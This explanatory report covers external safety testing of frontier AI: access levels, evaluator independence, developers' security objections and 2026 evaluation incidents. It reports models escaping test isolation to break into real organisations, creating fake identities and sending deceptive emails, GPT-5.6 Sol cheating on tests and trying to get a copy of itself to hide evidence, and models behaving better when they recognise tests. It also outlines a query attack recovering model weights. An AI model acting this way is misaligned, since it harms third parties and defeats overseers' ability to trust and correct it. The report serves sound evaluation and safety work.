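# How to keep outside safety testing of AI going when deep access is hard to give or no independent evaluator exists

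## What does an outside safety evaluation need, and when is it missing?

External evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) is the testing or review of an AI model, or of its developer's safety practices, by people the developer does not employ. Most of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop. An evaluator typically gives a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyses the responses. Some evaluations measure what the model can do, for example in hacking or biology. Others look for problematic behaviour, such as lying or taking actions nobody assigned, and still others assess the company's safety procedures (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). A developer can use the results to add safeguards, postpone a release, or fix a problem and test again.

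An outside evaluator needs enough access to the model and its developer to find any safety problems, and enough independence from the developer to report them. Often either the access or the independence is missing, and sometimes no competent evaluator exists.

### Why the developer's own tests are not enough

Developers test their own models at length and know them better than anyone else, but they also control the process. Evaluation requires data, logs and model access that the companies hold, so they largely decide what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays, what the public sees and how to interpret the results, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. A company racing to release a model also has a reason to stop testing once the results are convenient.

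Even a developer acting in good faith can miss problems when it tests its own models. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI credits outside assessors with protecting it against blind spots and "self-confirmation". Its example is gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download. Before releasing them, OpenAI deliberately trained them towards harmful uses to estimate the worst a malicious actor could achieve. Outside reviewers read the methods and results, and OpenAI changed the procedure in response to their comments.

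Outside tests have weaknesses that affect the developer's tests just as much. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to generalize results far beyond the test's specific settings. This is harder still when a model recognizes that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), because it may behave differently when it believes nobody is watching.

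The field is small: a few dozen organisations worldwide, by the estimate of Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom campaigns for independent verification of AI. Six names come up repeatedly:

- METR, a nonprofit, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own and how far they can speed up AI research.
- Apollo Research tests whether models covertly work against their developers' control.
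- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes that nonprofit's current work, a review of how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviours such as deception and manipulation.
- SecureBio, also a nonprofit, tests biological capabilities and the safeguards around them.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gives priority to chemical, biological and cyber misuse, effects on individuals and society, and autonomous systems, according to UK AISI.
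- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, works with developers under voluntary agreements such as the one in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

### The three parts of access

A developer can grant or withhold different kinds of access separately. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides them into access to the model, information about the model, and time.

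Evaluators can have three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's internals. The outputs may include the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before its answer. A biology evaluator can put the same laboratory questions to the public version and to a helpful-only model, a version without trained refusals. If only the helpful-only model answers well, the knowledge is present and the refusals keep users from getting it. Black-box testing is limited because evaluators can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs.

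Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs. Suppose a model picks the correct option in a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. An evaluator who can read the output probabilities gets that figure from a single query, at least when the model answers without reasoning first, whereas asking the question 100 times gives only an estimate with a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points. Charnock and colleagues also count fine-tuning (further training) on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses.

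White-box access gives evaluators full use of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up), activations (the values that pass through it as it works) and gradients (which show how a small change in each internal value would alter the output). It also lets them train the model further in any way. If a model fails a hacking task, evaluators can use gradients to compute a change to its activations that pushes it towards a real attempt. If the changed model succeeds, its earlier failure did not prove that it lacked the ability. Researchers have used such attacks on open models to find harmful abilities that testing only inputs and outputs had missed. When Charnock and colleagues wrote their paper, no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model.

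Information about the model covers its training data, the configuration in which people will use it, the developer's own test results, and the safeguards. If a model fails to answer a dangerous question, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) may show whether it lacked the knowledge or had been instructed not to answer. Full internal reports can also expose selective reporting, such as giving only results obtained with safeguards on, which make a system look safer than it would be after someone defeats them. Developers can also provide much less than this. OpenAI once gave METR only a statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own.

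Time is what evaluators most visibly lack. With one to three weeks, they can run existing tests and catch obvious vulnerabilities, but they usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. The AEF-1 standard, a set of minimum operating conditions that several evaluators have adopted, states that 20 business days are often necessary. NPR reported that SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five days for GPT-6 Astra, reduced its plans to fit, and received four. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, documents another case, in which Apollo gave no formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. Longer windows have a drawback besides delay, because developers keep changing a model up to its release and the version under test may differ from the one the public gets.

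Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into three Access Levels (AL1 to AL3), each including the one before. They intend the levels to match three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with helpful-only versions, chain of thought and safety filters that evaluators can switch off | System prompt, broad training topics, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates; low-risk models |
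| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning on custom data, output probabilities and control over sampling | Adds tool and run-time settings, and detailed internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Adds full activations, gradients and custom training objectives | Adds a breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability; release decisions that hang on the results |

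SecureBio's four days with Astra were far too short to meet even AL1's modest-sounding requirements. The paper nevertheless considers AL2 clearly within reach of frontier companies today, though it bases this judgement on public information, and companies may have private arrangements that differ.

Good access of one kind does not make up for poor access of another. For example, an evaluator who has all the training data but sees only the model's outputs will still find it very hard to detect a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on harmful behaviour. Deeper access also takes longer to use, so white-box tools may add little if the evaluator has only a week.

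### Access and independence

An evaluator is independent when it can choose its methods, reach conclusions and publish them without depending on the developer's approval or money. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) also requires that the evaluator be free from undue influence by whoever supplies the computing power or other infrastructure, and that it be able to run and repeat the tests and keep the work going over time.

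An evaluator can have access without independence. OpenAI's published contract excerpts from 2025 require outside testers to get written approval before publishing their work, and they class the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. A tester may therefore read an unreleased model's raw chain of thought and still need permission to tell anyone about it. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and METR and Apollo have both published reports after such review. SecureBio gives developers less control over publication. They may identify confidential business information for redaction (removal from the public report), but they may not hide unfavourable findings.

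The same gap appears with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company for an agreed period. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November 2026, and the resources on offer include source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But OpenAI selects which staff the Apollo team may speak to, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.)

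In the reverse case, the evaluator is independent of the developer but gets no help from it. METR labels its 2025 evaluations of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen "No company involvement". Both developers publish the weights of many of their models, so METR could run them without permission, but it had no information from the developers and no chance to test before release. Outsiders are worse off with a closed model, because they can test only the commercial version, whose safeguards can hide what the model can do.

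Few evaluators are fully independent of AI companies or fully dependent on them. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it has disclosed that its free use of companies' models and its work with unreleased ones give it an incentive to stay on good terms with those companies. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs but refuses any funding that depends on the results.

### Where access or the evaluator is missing

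Some models are too sensitive to hand over, because anyone with a copy of the weights can remove the model's safeguards. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities, meaning that with the right tools the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company responded by isolating the model more strictly and encrypting its saved copies. It probably would not send those copies to an outside laboratory.

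Outsiders may also have no public version of a model to test during internal deployment, when a developer uses the model inside the company. The model may write code or run experiments for months before release, or may never be released. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most third-party evaluations so far have given evaluators no access to developers' live internal systems. One attempt to change this is a four-month Apollo Research project at OpenAI, described in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It will examine several questions, including whether models try to subvert oversight while employees are using them.

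A developer may also be unwilling to give deep access, and may refuse outright or offer only a few days with a restricted version. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that outside access to frontier systems depends on the developer's discretion and is often only black-box. METR's work on DeepSeek and Qwen is an example of testing without the developer's participation, though METR states only that the companies were not involved, so they may not have refused.

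Small developers may be willing to host an outside evaluation but unable to support one. Someone has to set up secure accounts, answer questions and supervise the evaluators, and Charnock and colleagues warn that even frontier companies may lack staff with the time and experience. Until February 2025, voluntary testing by the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, had involved only large companies, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. That month the institute authorised the company Scale AI to evaluate models on its behalf, under an agreement meant to open testing to developers of all sizes.

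Finally, there may be no qualified evaluator for the risk, the language or the country. The gpt-oss tests are an example of this shortage for a type of risk. OpenAI asked outsiders to review its experiments partly because few organisations beyond the major laboratories have the infrastructure and expertise to run them. The shortage is wider for languages and countries. The international network of government evaluators, NAAIMES (2026), has ten members, and Kenya is the only one in Africa. In the network's 2025 joint test of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models itself. Kenya clearly had people who could design a test in Kiswahili, but the public record does not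 show whether it could have repeated the evaluation alone.

Each setting leaves a different set of arrangements open.

| Setting | What is missing | Arrangements to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Weights too sensitive to share | White-box access on the evaluator's own machines | Testing through outputs alone; secure remote access to internals; evaluators inside the company |
| Model used only internally | A public version to test; information about its use | Evaluators inside the company; secure remote access to internals; review of the developer's own tests |
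| Unwilling developer | Early access, information and time | Testing without the developer's cooperation |
| Small developer with no staff to host evaluators | Staff time and secure facilities | Testing through outputs alone; review of the developer's own tests; help from a shared or public evaluator |
| No qualified evaluator for the risk, language or country | Competence, infrastructure or independence | Review of the developer's own tests; substitutes for the missing evaluator; building a lasting supply of evaluators |

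## Why do developers hesitate to give deep access, and which reasons hold up?

Developers who limit outside access have five main worries: thieves could take the weights, trade secrets could leak, someone could misuse a helpful-only model, hosting evaluators takes staff time, and testing delays releases. Most of the published work concerns security. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), examines the risks. The project had support from Google and help from 39 experts, some of them from AI companies and evaluators. The paper describes a stalemate in which developers restrict access because they fear breaches, and evaluators then lack the information they need to test properly.

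### Theft of the weights

A developer can't recall a copied file the way it can cancel an evaluator's account. In 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers the files containing its LLaMA model's full weights, and someone published them on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. This leak is the best evidence for the objection to deep access, but it concerns only cases where outsiders receive their own copy. Evaluators can also study a model's internals on machines the developer controls, or inside a secure enclave (a hardware-protected part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read).

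Keeping the weights in-house does not remove the risk, because a model's outputs also reveal information about the model. In 2025 OpenAI alleged that the Chinese developer DeepSeek may have used large numbers of queries to train its own models on OpenAI's outputs, a practice called distillation that requires only black-box access.

Output probabilities, which are part of grey-box access, can reveal more. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) shows that they can reveal a model's hidden dimension, which developers often keep secret. A language model's last step turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The hidden dimension is the length of that internal list. If the list is x, with h entries, and the scores are z, with V entries, then z = Wx, where W is a fixed table of weights with V rows and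 h columns. V is usually far larger than h. Because W is the same for every prompt, all the score lists are mixtures of the same h patterns. Someone who collects more than h score lists can calculate how many patterns they contain, which is the hidden dimension. Output probabilities give the scores up to a constant, which is enough for this calculation.

The researchers spent under $20 on queries to find the hidden dimensions of two small OpenAI models, Ada (1,024) and Babbage (2,048), and to recover the weight matrix W for both in an equivalent form. OpenAI and Google then changed their public interfaces to make the attack harder. OpenAI, for example, restricted using output probabilities together with a setting that boosts chosen tokens.

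The attack recovers one layer, a small part of the model, and ordinary customers could carry it out. That is a good reason not to offer detailed probabilities to every customer, but a much weaker reason to refuse them to a named evaluator, because the developer can log the evaluator's queries and forbid this use by contract.

### Trade secrets and rival clients

Deep access also includes information about how the developer built the model. Someone who learns enough about the training methods and data could build a similar model without stealing any weights. Hurel and colleagues call this capability reconstruction and rate access to training data as a high risk for it. Their main example is a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with stealing secrets about the company's AI computing centres. He was an insider, so refusing outside evaluators would not have prevented the alleged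 theft.

None of the paper's examples involves an evaluator passing one company's secrets to another. But companies disclose few incidents, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that evaluators keep secrets safe. The worry about leaks to rivals is also reasonable because the same few organisations test models for competing developers.

In February, METR (2026) described how it separates this work. It sorts information into six confidentiality levels. Only the researchers working on an evaluation can query an unreleased model or see its outputs, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Each evaluation has its own secret copy of the code. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and they may comment on AI companies using only public information.

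The policy also covers less obvious leaks, such as a meeting title on a room-booking screen, which can reveal a client's name. If staff say that METR does not have access to one model, refusing to answer about another suggests that METR has access to that one. Staff must be careful about betting on public prediction markets when they may have inside knowledge. METR keeps a log of slips and near misses, but it has not said how many there have been, so an outsider cannot judge how well the rules work.

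### How secure are the evaluators themselves?

Confidentiality rules do not help if attackers can get into the evaluator's systems. On 31 August METR (2026) reported two security incidents from earlier in the year, both of which it considered near misses.

In March, a METR researcher ran an application on a personal cloud server that held a METR key to publicly available models. A fault in the application silently switched off its login check, which left it open to the internet for several days. Attackers took the key and used about $600,000 of computing credits over three weeks. METR did not notice because its evaluations often produce very heavy use, and because the developer had donated the credits, so there was no bill.

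In May, METR learned that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps for access to frontier models. It shut down nearly all its public services, then restored one a few days later without noticing a bug that could have exposed a database of unpublished evaluation data. The database was supposed to cover only non-sensitive models, but METR had accidentally included some outputs from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it or seen any private data.

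METR's internal barriers limited the damage in March because the researcher had no sensitive access and the stolen key worked only for public models. In May the barrier failed, and METR was partly lucky. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal systems and added spending alerts where it can. This account comes from METR's own post, although an outside security firm checked its findings on the March theft. METR showed the post to several AI companies before publication and made minor wording changes in response.

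A developer could reasonably conclude that a nonprofit evaluator is easier to break into than a large AI company. But how much harm a break-in could do depends on what the evaluator holds. METR's list of its most sensitive holdings includes keys to unreleased models, hidden chains of thought and information about training, but not model weights.

### RUSI's framework for matching access to controls

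In their RUSI paper, Hurel and colleagues want developers to match protections to the access an evaluator needs, instead of restricting everything. They borrow the labels AL1, AL2 and AL3 from Charnock and colleagues for black-box, grey-box and white-box access. But Charnock and colleagues include the chain of thought and the system prompt in AL1, while the RUSI paper puts the raw chain of thought and system prompts in AL2. Although the RUSI paper calls for common terms, a developer and an evaluator could therefore agree on "AL1" and expect different things.

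The framework's central matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to seven security risks and to weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real-world harm. "High" means an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" means the access helps an attacker noticeably, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. A separate table lists controls for all but one of these risks.

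Suppose an evaluator wants to read a model's activations to look for signs of deception. The developer finds the row for reading internals, which has high ratings for theft and accidental exposure and medium ratings for four other risks. It then looks up the controls for theft, which include a secure enclave or an environment that blocks exports, logs of every session, background screening of the evaluator's staff, and a contract that requires the evaluator to destroy the data afterwards. The developer is responsible for the technical controls and shares most of the others with the evaluator.

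| Access | Tiers | Risks with a high rating | Some of the controls for those risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | AL1–AL2 | Bypass of safeguards | Limited testing periods; agreed rules for disclosing flaws |
| Reading internals | AL2–AL3 | Theft; accidental exposure | Secure enclaves; no exports; session logs |
| Changing internals | AL2–AL3 | Manipulation of the model; bypass of safeguards; weaponisation; access that outlasts the agreement | Isolated fine-tuning; vetting of evaluators; credentials that expire automatically |
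| System settings | AL1–AL2 | None | – |
| Training data | AL2–AL3 | Capability reconstruction; accidental exposure | Need-to-know approval; tools that block data loss |
| Test data and results | AL1–AL2 | Accidental exposure | Security training; duty to report incidents |
| Tools and test environment | AL1–AL2 | Access that outlasts the agreement | Automatic expiry; checks when the work ends |
| Computing infrastructure | AL2–AL3 | Stolen credentials; access that outlasts the agreement | Hardware security keys; a security assessment before access begins |

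Every kind of access carries some risk, including black-box access. Deeper access does not increase every risk. For example, sending queries has a higher risk rating for bypassing safeguards than reading internals does. The ability to change internals is the most dangerous overall, but the paper's table of controls has no entry for manipulation of the model, one of the main dangers of that access. Isolated fine-tuning, which the paper lists under another risk, would help only partly.

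The ratings are meant only as indicative, and some of the threats are still hypothetical. The framework covers only access to closed models by evaluation companies and independent researchers, not access by regulators or the police. It concentrates on what people do with their access and leaves out most harm from a model's own misbehaviour, an omission that had become important within three months of publication.

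### Misuse of helpful-only models

A helpful-only model will answer dangerous requests from anyone who can reach it. METR treats access to models without safeguards as sensitive for this reason. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers vet evaluators and require them to report dangerous capabilities within a set number of hours.

None of the known cases of criminal misuse in their paper came from evaluators. One criminal used Anthropic's commercial coding product in attacks that may have affected at least 17 organisations. Another built a hacking assistant, WormGPT, from an open model. Criminals can therefore get models elsewhere, although a helpful-only version of a much stronger model would be more useful to them. The attackers who probed METR's systems in May may have been looking for something like that. Vetting and short-lived credentials reduce this risk, but a stolen model would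 still be dangerous.

### Tests that reached real organisations

Third-party testing caused harm in 2026 when models attacked real organisations during tests of their hacking ability, but no evaluator misused a model. In these tests, called capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Developers often switch off some safeguards so that evaluators can measure what the model can do.

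Anthropic began checking its records after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, or about 1 in 23,500, models broke into the systems of three real organisations. All six runs took place in, or in connection with, test environments run by Irregular, a contractor that tests models for several developers.

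The models were told they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and neither company noticed. At one organisation, the model obtained login credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data. In another case, harmful software the model had published ran on 15 real systems, and the model used what the software collected to enter a security company's infrastructure. The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not detected anything.

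The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered that they might be real but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. All three models lacked the usual filters and monitoring but still had their safety training. None was a helpful-only model, so withholding such models would not have prevented the incidents.

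OpenAI's models were also involved. OpenAI reports in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) that one of its models broke into a real website during an Irregular test because the site's name matched the fictional target's. Meta had a similar incident, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), so one contractor's mistake affected three competing developers.

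Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the problem to a single test scenario and human error. The company had checked the fictional name but missed the real site. The paper adds that models left the simulation in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced runs, usually after hundreds of steps. It also says that ordinary monitoring tools struggle to spot this because the permitted activity looks like an attack too. This account is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's, which describes three different scenarios. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that security experts criticised Irregular for leaving important questions open, and that the company did not say how many incidents there had been in total.

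A separate incident at UK AISI had a different cause. The institute deliberately gave the models internet access so they could find their own tools, as a human attacker would. It told them which networks they could attack and which systems were off limits, but did not explain how they could use the open internet. OpenAI reports that the institute later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which used real outside accounts and services without permission. The Record reported that in the same evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake online identities, put malicious code into a real software project and sent deceptive emails to its developers. UK AISI noticed unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began and contained the activity within about an hour.

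### How the developers responded

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. By 31 August it had resumed them, including those run by outsiders, under conditions described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must now commit to several practices:

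- Tests run in an isolated environment with no internet access by default, and the evaluator confirms this before each evaluation.
- The evaluator first has the model look for ways out of the environment, under close human supervision.
- The evaluator checks that the task is solvable, because models are more likely to stray when it is not.
- The instructions state what the model may and may not do. "You should not access the internet" is safer than "You do not have internet access", which may turn out to be false.
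- A monitoring system watches each run, ends it if the model goes out of bounds and alerts a person.

Evaluators that need internet access for a test must arrange it with Anthropic first. The company admitted that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

OpenAI's response on 4 August was less specific. The company promised to review how it identifies high-risk tests, approves internet access and reduced safeguards, and sets rules for isolation, monitoring and reporting, but it announced no new terms. Semafor reported that Irregular cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a better way to contain them. But real attackers use the internet, so a model tested without it may appear less capable than it would be in their hands.

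The incidents do not show that outside testing is more dangerous than a developer's own testing. The break-in at Hugging Face began in an OpenAI test environment. Anthropic also found faulty isolation in some of its internal evaluations, although none of those faults led to a break-in elsewhere. Anthropic credits outside testers from the United States and United Kingdom governments with having "materially improved" its security.

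### Staff time and delay

Little public evidence shows how much staff time outside evaluations take from developers. OpenAI spent several weeks sharing records and methods and collecting recommendations when it asked outsiders to review its tests of gpt-oss. In two projects listed by METR, one METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents, and two people, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. Both projects found new vulnerabilities. Small visiting teams can evidently do useful work, but these figures leave out the hours the companies' own staff spent on the projects.

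Much of the staff cost probably comes from setting up each evaluation from scratch. Standard contracts and a permanent test environment would spread that cost over many evaluations. They would help a large developer more than a small one, which may host an outside evaluation only once.

Delay is a stronger objection when the results must arrive before a release, but some testing has no such deadline. UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 as a continuing project across several products, and OpenAI did not tie it to a particular launch. Tests of a new model's capabilities are harder to separate from its release, because evaluators need something close to the final version.

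Saving time can also make tests less safe. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. It does not blame this schedule for its mistake, but two or three days leave little time to check the isolation, confirm that every task is solvable and read suspicious records. Evaluators will struggle to meet the conditions Anthropic now imposes on that schedule unless they do most of the preparation before they receive the model.

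### Which objections are about access itself?

Some risk remains even when both sides organise the work well. A developer cannot recall stolen weights or make an evaluator forget a trade secret. These risks justify keeping the weights on the developer's machines and sharing only the information a test requires. They do not justify limiting evaluators to a model's outputs, since evaluators can read activations or run an approved analysis without taking a copy of the weights. Malicious users could also still do harm with helpful-only models, and a test that informs a release decision will always take some time.

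Poor arrangements explain most of the harm and near misses of 2026. Irregular left an internet connection open, UK AISI gave its models incomplete rules, and METR had a key on a personal server and sensitive records in the wrong database. None of the published accounts mentions outsiders having access to a model's weights or activations. Refusing white-box access alone would not have prevented these incidents.

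But better arrangements may not always be enough. Irregular believes that existing safeguards, properly applied, could have prevented most incidents of this kind, but that this may change as models improve. The models that reached Hugging Face escaped a closed environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. If such escapes become common, containing the model will be a problem in every test of dangerous capabilities, whether the developer or an outsider runs it.

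## How much can outsiders learn from a model's outputs alone?

Most outside evaluators get only black-box access. Black-box tests can show convincingly that a model is dangerous, but they are much weaker evidence that it is safe. This is because the evaluators may not have tried the right input or run it often enough, and the model may have detected that it was being tested.

### How a pre-release evaluation runs

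METR's two published pre-release evaluations of 2026 show the usual steps. One covered OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and the other covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

The evaluator and the developer first agree on access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and used the model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), the raw chain of thought, and written answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR did not state how long its access lasted. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had API access for 10 business days. Charnock and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice calls for at least 20 for most evaluations.

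The evaluator then chooses tasks that fit its question. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. With Opus 5.5, METR asked whether using the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's AI research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR's five tasks included a test of conceptual reasoning and a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

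Evaluators next try to get the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. A language model only produces text, so evaluators connect it to a harness, a program that lets it run commands, see the results and try again. A poor harness can make a capable model look weak. This is presumably why OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up the harness of its coding agent, Codex.

A score from a single budget can also mislead, because an agent may be better value than a person on a small budget and worse on a large one. In a July post on the speedrun, METR (2026) proposed comparing people and AI agents by what they achieve for the same money, counting labour, AI use and computing power for experiments. It estimated that each further 1% improvement in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

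METR scores the coding tasks by relating the model's success rate to the time each task takes a skilled person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This estimate becomes very uncertain when a model solves some of the hardest tasks, because there are few failures left from which to estimate the model's upper limit. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of 12 hours and a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

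Finally, the evaluator writes a report and the developer reviews it. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol and could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR did not change its conclusions or tone, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Anthropic could review and edit the Opus 5.5 summary, and METR approved the final text.

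Testing Opus 5.5 on tasks could help answer METR's first question much more than its second, which concerns Anthropic's past progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that its internal measures showed no sustained AI-driven doubling of its pace of development, and that external testing was consistent with this. METR was meanwhile working on a second project at Anthropic, using interviews with staff and data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models at close to twice the earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The two findings do not contradict each other, because METR's estimate has a wide range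 and includes newer models. That estimate also drew on task scores, through Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, but it covered unreleased models, which tests of Opus 5.5 alone could not.

### Why a score needs the transcripts

METR counts a run as cheating when the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy the task forbids. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted concealed source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

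The estimated time horizon changed more than twentyfold depending on how METR treated those runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

A scoring program that recorded only passes and failures would have given the highest figure, because it would have counted runs where the model passed the tests without solving the task. Evaluators need the transcripts, the full records of what the model did, to identify this cheating. When METR left out the cheating runs, it had no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

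METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so the main conclusion of an outside evaluation depended partly on the developer's own data.

The cheating was also a safety finding. OpenAI told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported these incidents, because OpenAI's monitoring would then probably catch worse tendencies too. But a future model that misbehaves less visibly may have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional pre-release evaluation can't check for this, because checking requires deep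 access to the developer's internal systems.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. If an evaluator sees none in 300 runs, solving (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on p of 0.99%. If an evaluator sees none in n runs and n is large, the bound is approximately 3/n.

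The test result is consistent with a misbehavior rate just under 1%, which could still matter a great deal. If people used the model for a million similar tasks a day, it could misbehave nearly 10,000 times.

Rare behaviour takes far more runs to find. If a model does something once in 10,000 runs on average, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. That is 3% for 300 runs and 95% for about 30,000. The break-ins that Anthropic found in its cyber evaluations occurred in about 1 in 23,500 runs, so an evaluator would need roughly 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. At $1 a run, 30,000 runs cost $30,000. If each run is a long task that costs $50, the total is $1.5 million.

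These figures also hold only if the runs are independent, and often they are not. An evaluator might get 300 runs by repeating each of 10 scenarios 30 times. If each scenario comes out the same way every time, the evaluator has only 10 independent observations, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 1%. An evaluator therefore learns more from running varied scenarios than from repeating a few.

### When the model recognises the test

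Both calculations describe how the model behaves under test conditions. They apply to real use only if it behaves the same way there.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes a test of this assumption on OpenAI's o3 model. The researchers edited o3's chain of thought and measured how often it took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Removing reasoning about being in an evaluation raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such reasoning lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Editing a model's reasoning might disturb its behaviour in other ways, but the two edits had opposite effects, as we would expect if awareness of the test improves behaviour.

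If the model recognises 90% of the 300 clean runs as tests and always behaves well when it does, only the other 30 provide evidence about real use, and the upper bound rises from about 1% to 9.5%. If it recognises every test, no number of runs can set an upper bound.

An evaluator who sees only outputs cannot tell how large this correction should be. The chain of thought helps when the model writes that it may be in a test, as Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark have done. But a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic studied the activations of its Claude Mythos Preview model and found unstated awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. Another Anthropic technique, which translates activations into text, found signs of unstated awareness 16% of the time.

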